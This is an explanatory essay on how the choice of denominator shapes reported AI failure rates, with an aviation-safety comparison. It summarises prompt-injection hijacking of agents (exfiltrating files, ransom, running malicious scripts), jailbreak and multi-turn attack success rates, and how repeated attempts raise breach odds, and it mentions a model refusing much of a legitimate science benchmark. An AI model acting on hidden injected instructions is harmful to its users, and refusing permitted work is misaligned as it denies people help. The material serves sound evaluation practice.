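# Choosing the denominator when reporting AI model failure rates to decision-makers

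## What a failure rate counts, and which decisions rest on it

A failure rate is a fraction whose numerator is the number of times an AI model failed in testing and whose denominator is the number of chances it had to fail. Companies that build large AI models measure many of these rates before release and publish some of them in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. What counts as a failure depends on what the testers are worried about. It might be a chatbot explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or a coding agent deleting files without permission.

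Chances to fail are harder to count than failures, because someone must first decide what counts as one chance. The unit could be an attempt, a scenario, a conversation or a user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the "hijacking scenario" as its unit for testing agents, which are AI models that act through software tools such as email or a file system. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Each scenario adds one to the denominator, and it also adds one to the numerator if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

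Testers must also decide which results belong together. A pathway is a route by which a failure can happen, such as a type of product, a kind of harm or a kind of attack. Many models now have several pathways because people chat with them, let them write and run code, and let them operate a computer with the mouse and keyboard. The example that follows uses an invented model with those three pathways.

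| Pathway | Tests | Failures | Pathway-specific rate | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Coding agent | 900 | 9 | 1% | 9% |
| Computer use | 100 | 12 | 12% | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | | 100% |

The same tests of the same model can give three different failure rates. The pooled rate, which divides all 30 failures by all 10,000 tests, is 0.3%. The equal-weight average, which is the mean of the three pathway-specific rates regardless of how many tests each pathway had, is about 4.4%. The worst pathway's rate is 12%. If company policy forbids release above 1%, the model passes comfortably on the pooled rate, but the equal-weight average is about four times the limit and the worst pathway's rate is twelve times the limit.

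### Why the pooled rate follows the test plan

Let pathway *i* have *n*ᵢ tests and *f*ᵢ failures, and let *N* be the total number of tests. The rate on that pathway is *r*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ, so its failures number *n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Adding up the failures and dividing by *N* gives

*r* = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) *r*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the share of all tests that fell on pathway *i*. The pooled rate is therefore a weighted average, and its weights are those shares. For the invented model the sum runs 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 12%, or 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.12%. Computer use supplies the largest part of the total even though it received one test in a hundred.

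Whoever designs the tests sets these weights, often without meaning to. Chat tests are cheap, since a script can send thousands of prompts in an afternoon. A computer-use test needs a simulated desktop and many steps, and sometimes a person to check what happened. Budgets therefore push the weights towards chat, regardless of risk. If the team had run 1,000 computer-use tests and seen the same 12% fail, the pooled rate would have been 138 in 10,900, or 1.3%, which is above the limit. If it had instead added 90,000 chat tests at the old chat failure rate, the pooled rate would have dropped to 0.19%. A developer could therefore lower the reported rate by adding chat tests, without fixing anything.

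The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to rank models. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) write a benchmark score as a weighted mean over subdomains, with each subdomain weighted by its share of the questions. They examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, and built an index of how evenly each model's performance was spread across the subdomains. They then removed questions that closely resembled others, cutting most heavily where performance was most uneven, and scored the models again. Accuracy barely changed on the even benchmarks but shifted by statistically significant amounts on uneven ones, including PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. An error rate is one minus accuracy, so it also depends on the mix of questions when performance differs a lot between subdomains.

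A reader also cannot work back from the pooled rate to its parts. A second invented model with 30 failures in chat and none anywhere else would also score 0.3%, but it would need quite different repairs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a starker example from the study of opinions. Two groups of equal size favour an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that imitates them swaps the two probabilities. Averaged over both groups, the model matches the humans perfectly at 0.5. The paper presents this as a mathematical possibility and does not claim to have observed it in a model, but the possibility is enough to show that agreement in the whole does not imply agreement in the parts.

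The equal-weight average ignores the test budget, but giving each pathway a weight of one third implies that a chat failure and a computer-use failure deserve the same attention. The average also depends on how finely the pathways are divided. If chat is split into English and other languages, each failing 0.1% of the time, the average falls from 4.4% to 3.3%. Splitting a safe pathway does not change the worst-pathway figure, but merging pathways can. Combining computer use with the coding agent lowers the worst rate to 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. Every summary of several pathways involves a judgement about what matters, so it makes sense to start with the person who will use it.

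### Who acts on the figures

Inside a company, that person often sits on a safety board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model and halt its release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows the company's restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had on many other occasions asked for information or more data before its final review.

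The European Union's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can fine a provider merely for refusing a request for information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

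Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), a provider of one of the most advanced models identifies the large-scale risks the model poses, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. A single pooled figure is poorly suited to this procedure, since a provider cannot analyse each risk with a number that mixes them all. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that links its practices to this code and to a Californian transparency law, which suggests that figures prepared for one reader will increasingly reach others.

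Government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests and develop new attacks. Buyers have to choose between products, and CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes them among the intended readers of its February 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI testing. A hospital that wants an assistant to summarise letters has little use for the failure rate of a coding agent it won't use.

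### Matching the denominator to the decision

These readers face four common kinds of decision, and each calls for a different rate.

| Decision | Rate that fits | In the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm should we expect in ordinary use? | Pooled rate, with weights taken from real use | Above 1% if computer use makes up more than a twelfth of real use |
| May this product or feature go on sale? | The rate on that pathway | Chat 0.1%, coding agent 1%, computer use 12% |
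| Will the model hold against someone who picks the weakest route? | The worst pathway | 12% |
| Is the new version safer than the old one? | Standardised rate, with one fixed set of weights for both versions | Needs the same three rates for the other version |

Pooling is right for estimating expected harm if the weights match exposure, the amount of real use during which failures could occur. The test plan gave computer use a weight of 1%. If customers spend 10% of their sessions on it, computer use alone contributes 1.2 percentage points, which exceeds the limit even if nothing else fails. Real use also shifts after release, so a pooled rate that was accurate at launch can become wrong even if the rate for each pathway stays the same.

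Expected harm depends on severity as well as frequency. CAISI's experiments used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so they are dated as a measure of what models can resist, but they still show why severity matters. Across five tasks that an attacker might give a hijacked agent, the average success rate was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI's staff warned against dismissing it because a single success would do far more damage than any number of harmless emails. A third task, downloading and running a malicious script, was both frequently successful and serious. A board couldn't tell these cases apart from the 57% average alone, and might fix the wrong one if it saw only the highest rate.

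The simplest decision is whether to release a single product. A company can release chat at 0.1% and hold back computer use at 12%, and averaging the two rates would not help with either choice. The coding agent's rate is exactly 1%, which is the limit, so its release depends on whether the rule says "below" or "no more than" 1%. Companies do divide releases in this way. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, reserves the right to give full functionality only to trusted parties and to offer different features in consumer apps than to businesses.

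The average failure rate across chat, code and computer use is irrelevant when someone is trying to make the model leak data. An attacker will find the route that fails most often, here computer use at 12%, and keep using it, and repeated attempts further raise the chance of success. The right denominator is therefore attempts on the worst pathway the attacker can reach. If only a few vetted customers have access to computer use, the worst rate for a member of the public is the coding agent's 1%.

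A pooled failure rate can hide progress between versions. If the team tests the old version mostly on chat and the new one mostly on computer use, the pooled rate can rise even when every pathway has improved. A standardised rate removes the effect of this change in mix by weighting the pathways the same way for both versions.

Some results don't need a denominator. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often want to prove that a weakness exists. One successful attack is enough, and an engineer can start fixing the weakness without knowing how many other attacks failed.

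A numerical limit on failures is unclear if its denominator is unclear. xAI (2025) set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. An earlier version of the policy contained the same limits, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the biology and chemistry queries came with jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get a model past its refusals. Queries with and without jailbreaks give different failure rates, and the rate also depends on which jailbreak is used. In CAISI's tests, the choice of attack alone moved the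 success rate from 11%, for the strongest existing method, to 81%, for the strongest attack the testers developed against that particular model.

The honesty limit made no exception for a model's intended use. Yet *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI judged the MASK results of one model, Grok Code Fast 1, to be of no serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. That may well be a reasonable view of a coding product, but an exception made after the results are in looks like an excuse even when it has merit. xAI's framework of June 2026 no longer has the two numbers and instead requires that each identified risk and the overall risk be acceptable. This fits decisions about separate products better but leaves outsiders with no figure to check.

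### When two rates can be compared

All four decisions use a measured rate as evidence about something nobody has measured directly, such as next year's failures or an attacker's chances of success. Statisticians call the measured figure the estimate and the real-world quantity it is meant to estimate the estimand. The NeurIPS position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) uses this distinction to argue that two attack success rates support a conclusion about safety only if their estimands are comparable. An attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that get a model to do what it should refuse.

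Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that people tend to run together. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of tests and a rival in 40%. The descriptive claim is that the first did better in these tests, which is beyond dispute. The inferential claim is that it would also do better on prompts outside the tests, which requires a sound basis for generalizing from the sample to a wider population. The evaluative claim is that it is the better method, which also requires that the chosen quantity be a good measure of which method is better. They compare this to a drug trial in which 65% of treated patients and 40% of the others survive three years. The difference in survival within the trial is descriptive, but whether the drug would help other patients is an inference, and whether it is the better treatment also depends on side effects and perhaps cost.

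Claims about the invented model go through the same stages. "Thirty failures in 10,000 tests" is descriptive. "About 0.3% of uses will fail" is inferential, and false unless real use divides 90:9:1 as the tests did. "Safe enough to release" is evaluative. Most of the harm comes from the second step, which treats the failure rate in tests as the failure rate in real use.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a similar distinction for benchmarks. A reported accuracy can describe a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, or it can estimate performance on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate for the larger population is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Some pairs of models that NIST tested could differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A buyer who mistakes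 the first measure for the second may pay for a difference that does not exist in the wider population.

To pin down an estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the threat model of computer security, an explicit account of what an attacker wants and can do, and add probabilities to it. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s*, the success criteria, gives 1 if a response to a given prompt really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not. It stands for an ideal verdict, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke a written policy.
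- *D*, the goal distribution, assigns a probability to each harmful request that an attacker might make.
- *C*, the conditions, covers everything else that governs the attack, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For a single attempt, the estimand is then the probability that *s* equals 1 when someone draws a request from *D* and gives it to the model under *C*. If testers make several attempts per goal, they also have to state how the attempts combine into one success or failure. Changing any of these changes the estimand, although the name "attack success rate" stays the same. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each goal and the second had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

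Pathways are hard to compare because of *D*. Chat and computer use have different goal distributions, and testers write the two sets of tests separately, often without trying to match their difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues make this objection to comparisons between kinds of harm, since the tests for adult content may be much easier than those for hate speech. The 12% for computer use may likewise reflect harder tests rather than a weaker model. They do allow one clear case in which such rates are comparable, when both sets of requests follow the distribution that real users send. The gap then means that the model misbehaves more often on one kind of request in practice, which is what someone forecasting harm needs to know. It still does not show that the model is inherently weaker there, and a defender who reads "worst pathway" as "weakest pathway" is assuming that the testers tried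 equally hard on all of them.

Comparing failure rates requires comparable estimands and tests that measure them accurately. One common problem with the tests is that some prompts give the model no real chance to fail. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a large jailbreak study, and found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Those last two prompts still add to the denominator, and if the model answers them, they also count as failures in the numerator.

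The other trouble is the judge, the person or (more often) the AI model that decides whether each response was a failure. If the judge catches a share *TPR* of true failures and wrongly flags a share *FPR* of harmless responses, the rate that testers should expect to see is

*TPR* × α + *FPR* × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate. In one worked example, two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors fall differently on the two.

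A judge's errors distort low failure rates most. Suppose that the invented model's three rates are the true ones, and that a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The measured rate for computer use falls only slightly, from 12% to 11.7%. The chat rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, because only eight of the roughly 98 flagged conversations are real failures. Since chat makes up nine tenths of the tests, the pooled rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%, and the judge's mistakes push a model that had passed the 1% limit over it.

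## Choosing the unit: attempts, scenarios, conversations or users

Even with a perfect judge, the failure rate would depend on what the testers count as one test. In the invented model's computer-use tests, 12 of 100 attempts failed. Suppose the testers had built ten scenarios and run each one ten times. The model would have failed in 12% of attempts however the failures were spread across scenarios. But it would have failed at least once in 20% of scenarios if all 12 failures fell in two of them, and in 100% if every scenario had a failure.

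An attempt is the smallest of the usual units. A scenario covers all the attempts at one task, a conversation covers everything in one chat, and a user covers all of one person's conversations. Testers usually count a larger unit as a failure if anything inside it went wrong. When the groups are equal in size, moving to a larger unit therefore either raises the failure rate or leaves it unchanged.

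### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* each time someone makes a certain request, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that a single attempt produces no failure is 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that *k* attempts produce no failure is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

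P(at least one failure in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 392, the chance of no failure is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one is 98%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When *k* times *p* is small, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is close to *k* times *p*, so ten attempts at 0.1% each give about 1%. As *k* grows, the chance rises more slowly with each attempt and approaches 100%. At 1% per attempt, an attacker's overall chance reaches 50% on the 69th try.

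The number 392 comes from the jailbreak comparison described earlier, in which one method scored 0.89 with 392 responses to each request and its rival scored 0.31 with one. For the first method, a scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the researchers could have made the comparison fairer by trying 392 of the 500 candidate prompts the rival method had already produced for each request.

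Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 requests from a large jailbreak study, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They drew 50 responses to each request, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for the same model and plain requests with one response each, and 88% for its best jailbreak, which had about 50 tries. The judges and the model's settings were not identical, so the 83% and the 88% can't be ranked, but most of the original study's other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, well below the 83% from repetition alone.

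These figures show how much the counting method affects the reported rate, but they don't indicate how safe current systems are, because the models are old and some of the 160 requests were harmless. In these studies, the attack success rate is the share of goals the attacker reached, regardless of how many attacks that took.

### When some scenarios are easier to breach

The formula assumes that every request carries the same risk, which is rarely true. Suppose one scenario fails in 20% of attempts and another never fails, so the average is 10% per attempt. If both had a 10% risk, ten attempts would breach each one 65% of the time. With the actual risks, ten attempts breach the first 89% of the time and the second never, for an average of 45%.

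The chance of at least one breach in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, grows more slowly as *p* rises, so extra risk adds less to that chance in a weak scenario than in a strong one. For any given average rate per attempt, the equal-risk formula therefore gives the maximum share of scenarios that testers should expect to see breached. A result far below that maximum means that the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios.

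Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 allows this check because it reports one test by both attempts and scenarios. The test used prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that CAISI calls hijacking, against a coding agent. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 in all. Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", added safeguards that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

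| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |

Without probes, Fable 5.1 improved on its predecessor by 0.44 percentage points when measured by attempt, or about 35 fewer successes in 8,000, but did not improve when measured by scenario. Anthropic sensibly describes the two models as comparable. All 200 attempts at a scenario test the same weakness, so they are not 200 separate pieces of evidence about the model, and the effective sample size is closer to the 40 scenarios than the total of 8,000 attempts suggests.

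If all 40 scenarios had carried the same 9.26% risk per attempt, the chance of any given one withstanding 200 attempts would have been about four in a billion, yet nine did. The roughly 740 successes therefore came from the other 31 scenarios, an average of about 24 each. With 200 attempts per scenario, the same total could have come from as few as four. A reader who saw only the 9.26% couldn't tell whether the attacker had breached four scenarios or all 40.

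The unit also changes how effective the safeguard looks. The probes cut Fable 5.1's successful attempts by 78% but its breached scenarios by only 42%. The 78% is more relevant to a company worried about stray attacks that each get one try, and the 42% to a company worried about a determined attacker who can keep trying.

The choice of unit can change which model ranks higher. When Gray Swan used a stronger attacker with the probes on, 12.80% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 15.76% against Claude Sonnet 5, but Fable 5.1 was breached in 36 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 35. A difference of one scenario is too small to be good evidence that either model is better, but a marketing department could still report whichever unit favored its model. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

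Results at several values of *k* show the effect of the clustering. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the equal-risk formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The prediction is fairly close at ten but far too high at a hundred, because attacks succeed early in the weak scenarios and the later attempts are made against the strong ones. Testers who need the rate at a hundred attempts therefore have to measure it directly.

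The number of attempts allowed is part of the unit, and whoever reports the rate has to justify it. Anthropic calls its own set-up deliberately permissive. Real attackers seldom know the exact system they are attacking, and every extra try raises the chance of detection. If a company's monitoring reliably cuts off an attacker after ten tries, the company should use the ten-attempt rate, because a 200-attempt rate would overstate the danger. But the company needs evidence that the cut-off works, including against someone who opens a new account after each block.

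### Conversations and users

Chatbot tests often use a single turn, one prompt and one response, as the unit. But people trying to misuse a chatbot rarely stop after one prompt. They rephrase a refused request, break it into innocent-looking parts, or build up to it over several messages. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or a partner's, with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming results. This is a reason to check closely how they counted, but not to dismiss their findings.

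Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%. In multi-turn tests, they ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% in multi-turn tests, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. A buyer who compared these two models only on single prompts would have seen a gap of about 15 percentage points, but the gap in multi-turn tests was nearly 49.

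Three of the 15 models had much lower failure rates in the multi-turn tests than in the single-turn tests. Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points, from about 64% to 29%. Extra attempts at the same request can only raise the chance that at least one succeeds, so the content of the tests must have changed too. The single-turn set consists of fixed prompts, many built on templates such as impersonation or paraphrase, while the multi-turn set uses strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. The gap between a model's two rates therefore mixes the effect of a longer conversation with the effect of different tests. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points, which would have included eight of the 15. That is a reasonable threshold for a review, but the gap itself does not measure how well a model holds up over a longer conversation.

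The multi-turn denominator is also the number of attacks, not the number of conversations, as most readers would assume. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 each. For Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. If each of its conversations contained the average number of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, to about 54%, if no conversation had more than one. The conversation is the natural unit for a regulator asking how often a persistent user gets what they want, but the published rate does not show what share of conversations included a success.

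Neither set of rates estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use, as Conley and Chang explicitly state. They deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

Ordinary users matter more when the failure is an accident, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. The invented model fails in 0.1% of chat tests. If each test stands for one conversation and a typical user has 200 conversations a year, the formula gives an 18% chance that a user meets at least one failure in a year. The same performance can be reported as a failure in one conversation in a thousand or as a failure for almost one user in five each year.

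The per-user figure also depends on how failures cluster. Suppose all the failures come from questions about one rare illness, and only one user in 50 asks about it. Then at most 2% of users encounter a failure, but those users encounter about ten each per year. The rate per conversation is still 0.1%, so a company that looked only at that rate would miss a group of patients whom its product repeatedly fails.

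An attacker can also spread attempts across users. In an example from Anthropic, someone sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, where AI agents read it while summarising the mail. Each user faces only one attempt, so a per-user limit on attempts would never trigger. The outcomes are also correlated because every agent reads the same text, so an email that fools one agent will probably fool many. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the expected number of victims is ten, but that average could come from ten victims every time or from a thousand victims in one mailing out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both cases have the same rate per user but call for very different precautions.

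### When cost per success is more useful than a rate

All these rates treat attempts as equivalent, although one may cost a fraction of a cent and another forty dollars. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so a "success" here is a completed attack, the outcome a safety board fears.

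The figure follows from the same assumptions as the repeated-attempts formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, at an expected cost of *c*/*p*.

Irregular gives results from two of its own challenges. In one, which involved exploiting a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, for an expected cost of $224 per success. In the other, which involved moving through a network and using a known software flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, for an expected $965 per success. The network attack looks more than twice as feasible by success rate, but its expected cost per success is about four times as high. Part of the difference comes from the test design, since Irregular stopped runs on the encryption challenge after 100 steps and allowed 1,000 on the network challenge.

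The expected cost is an average, so someone who budgets exactly $224 for the encryption attack has about a 63% chance of success. For a 95% chance, they would need about three times as much.

Cost can also reverse a ranking of pathways. Suppose an attempt on the invented model costs one cent in chat and two dollars in computer use. With failure rates of 0.1% in chat and 12% in computer use, an attacker would spend an average of $10 per success in chat and about $17 in computer use. Computer use has 120 times the failure rate, but an attacker who could get the same thing from either would find chat cheaper. The earlier advice to look at the worst pathway when facing an attacker therefore holds only if attempts cost about the same on every pathway, or if the attacker is short of attempts rather than money.

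Cost per success is most useful when an attacker can retry freely, choose among many targets and walk away from failures. Irregular has in mind criminals with modest resources who try many targets, and its staff contrast them with a skilled, often state-backed group that is after one well-guarded system. A failed attempt on that system may alert the defenders and close the route for good, so the chance of success within the first few tries matters more than the cost of a hundred. Cost per success is also of little use for accidents, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, because nobody is paying for attempts. The sensible figure there is still the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use.

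The dollar figure goes out of date quickly. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting the number of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, so that readers can apply current prices. Attackers may also have better or worse tools than the testers, and a live target may have defenders that the test lacked. If a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success, and testers should instead report how much they spent before giving up, because zero successes after $10,000 is much stronger evidence than zero successes after $2.

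### What the testers leave out

Testers also need a rule for runs that crash, time out or return gibberish. Suppose that 20 of the invented model's 100 computer-use runs had crashed, and that the 12 failures came from the other 80. Dropping the crashes gives a failure rate of 15%. Keeping them in the denominator as passes gives 12%, and counting them as failures gives 32%. Dropping them is fair if the crashes had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. But if the simulated desktop tended to crash when the agent began deleting system files, dropping the crashes would remove the runs that the testers were looking for.

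There are good reasons to exclude some results. In the 392-response method, the researchers noticed that their judge was counting empty responses, which held only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker, as successful attacks, so they filtered these out, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. Readers still need to know how many results were excluded and whether they were also removed from the denominator. In its discussion of the coding tests, Anthropic reports some shares "of the requests that received a valid response" but does not state how many requests received no valid response.

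Refusals cause larger distortions. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests, and it refuses 80 and answers 20, five of them dangerously. The failure rate is 5% of requests or 25% of answers. Refusals belong in the denominator if the aim is to measure how often harmful requests get dangerous answers, because a refusal counts as a pass. The 25% rate covers only the cases where the model agreed to help.

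Refusing a legitimate request is a failure for the user, but testers disagree about how to score it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes the testing firm Vals AI's evaluation of Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when an older model answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The difference implies that Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Leaving out the refusals would give a score of at least 89%, which reflects the model's knowledge of science fairly well but overstates its usefulness to a scientist. Across all the firm's benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered the overall result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

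The hardest problem to notice is a test run in which the failure could not occur. An agent can't fall for hidden instructions on a web page it never opens. If such runs stay in the denominator, they count as passes, and a less capable agent that fails to reach the page looks safer than a competent one. For its browser tests, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64%. If the agent had reached the attack in only half of those runs, the reported rate would have been about 1.3%, even though the agent was just as susceptible.

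The 2.64% is therefore a rate per encounter with an attack, and most web pages contain none. Multiplying it by the share of pages that contain this kind of attack gives an estimate of the failure rate per page visited. If that share were one page in 10,000, the unprotected agent would fail about 2.6 times per million pages. The share has to come from records of real use, because Anthropic's testers put an attack in every environment.

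## How aviation chooses between flights, hours and miles

Airlines keep records of real use, which AI testers mostly lack. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight hours for the world's large commercial jets in 2025. Specialists disagree about which number to divide by. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) lists nine measures then in use, which divide accidents, destroyed aircraft or deaths by flights, hours, miles, passengers or a region's whole population. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the choice is not arbitrary, because each denominator involves an assumption about how risk arises, and accident records can show whether that assumption is true.

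### Why longer flights make an airline look safer

A rate per hour treats every hour in the air as equally risky. Of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jets from 1987 to 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. The other 14 began during take-off, climb, descent or landing. The flights in these accidents averaged 626 miles, a little less than the average of about 750 for all US domestic jet flights. If time in the air mattered much, they would have been longer than average.

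More recent figures fit the same pattern. Boeing estimates that cruise takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight and landing 1%. Between 2016 and 2025, 10% of fatal accidents happened during cruise and 35% during landing. The fatal accident rate per minute was therefore roughly 200 times as high during landing as during cruise.

Suppose that each flight carries a fixed risk *a* from taking off and landing, plus a risk *b* for every hour in the air. A flight of *h* hours then has a risk of *a* + *bh*, and its risk per hour is

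(*a* + *bh*) / *h* = *a*/*h* + *b*

As flights get longer, *a*/*h* shrinks and the hourly rate falls, even though *a* and *b* haven't changed. Boeing's totals since 1959 average about 2.0 hours per departure, and its 2025 figures average about 2.4. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the hourly rate for 2025 would still be about 17% below the long-run rate.

Barnett illustrates the problem with a trip from Montreal to Vancouver. Stops at Toronto and Calgary add almost nothing to the distance or flying time, so a rate per mile or per hour gives nearly the same risk with or without them. But the passenger takes off and lands three times instead of once, and Barnett puts the risk at roughly three times that of the nonstop flight. Including the risk during cruise lowers the ratio slightly. If an average flight has 14 parts of risk from take-off and landing and one from cruise, a nonstop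 flight about three times as long as the average has 14 + 3 = 17 parts. The trip with two stops has 42 + 3 = 45 parts, or 2.6 times as many.

Driving is different because a driver can crash on any mile, so safety figures for automated cars usually count miles. Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) cites an estimate that a sober, belted, middle-aged driver has a 1 in 6 million chance of dying on a 200-mile trip, and that this risk grows in proportion to distance. It puts the risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight of any length at 1 in 7 million. On those figures, driving is safer for trips under about 170 miles and flying is safer for longer ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has calculated deaths per passenger mile partly to compare flying with ground travel, but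 a single rate per mile can't show that the safer choice depends on distance.

### Counting the share of passengers killed

Analysts who divide by flights must still choose what to count in the numerator. If they count fatal accidents, a crash that kills all 300 passengers counts the same as one that kills a single passenger out of 300. Counting deaths has the opposite problem, because an airliner that flies into a mountain with 120 people aboard looks three times as bad as one carrying 40, even if the same error caused both crashes.

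Barnett prefers the Q-statistic, which is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

*Q* = *V* / *N*

*N* is the number of flights, and *V* is the sum across flights of the share of passengers killed. A safe landing adds 0 to *V*, a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2, and a crash with no survivors adds 1. From 1987 to 1996, the big established US airlines made 44.7 million domestic flights, and *V* was 6.63. Dividing *V* by *N* gives 0.148 per million flights, or about 1 in 6.7 million, which Barnett and Wang round to 1 in 6.5 million. Someone who took one of these flights every day would go about 18,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

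The choice of measure would hardly matter if the others rose and fell with *Q*. To check, Barnett calculated all nine for US domestic airline flights in each year from 1987 to 2006 and correlated the other eight with *Q*. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

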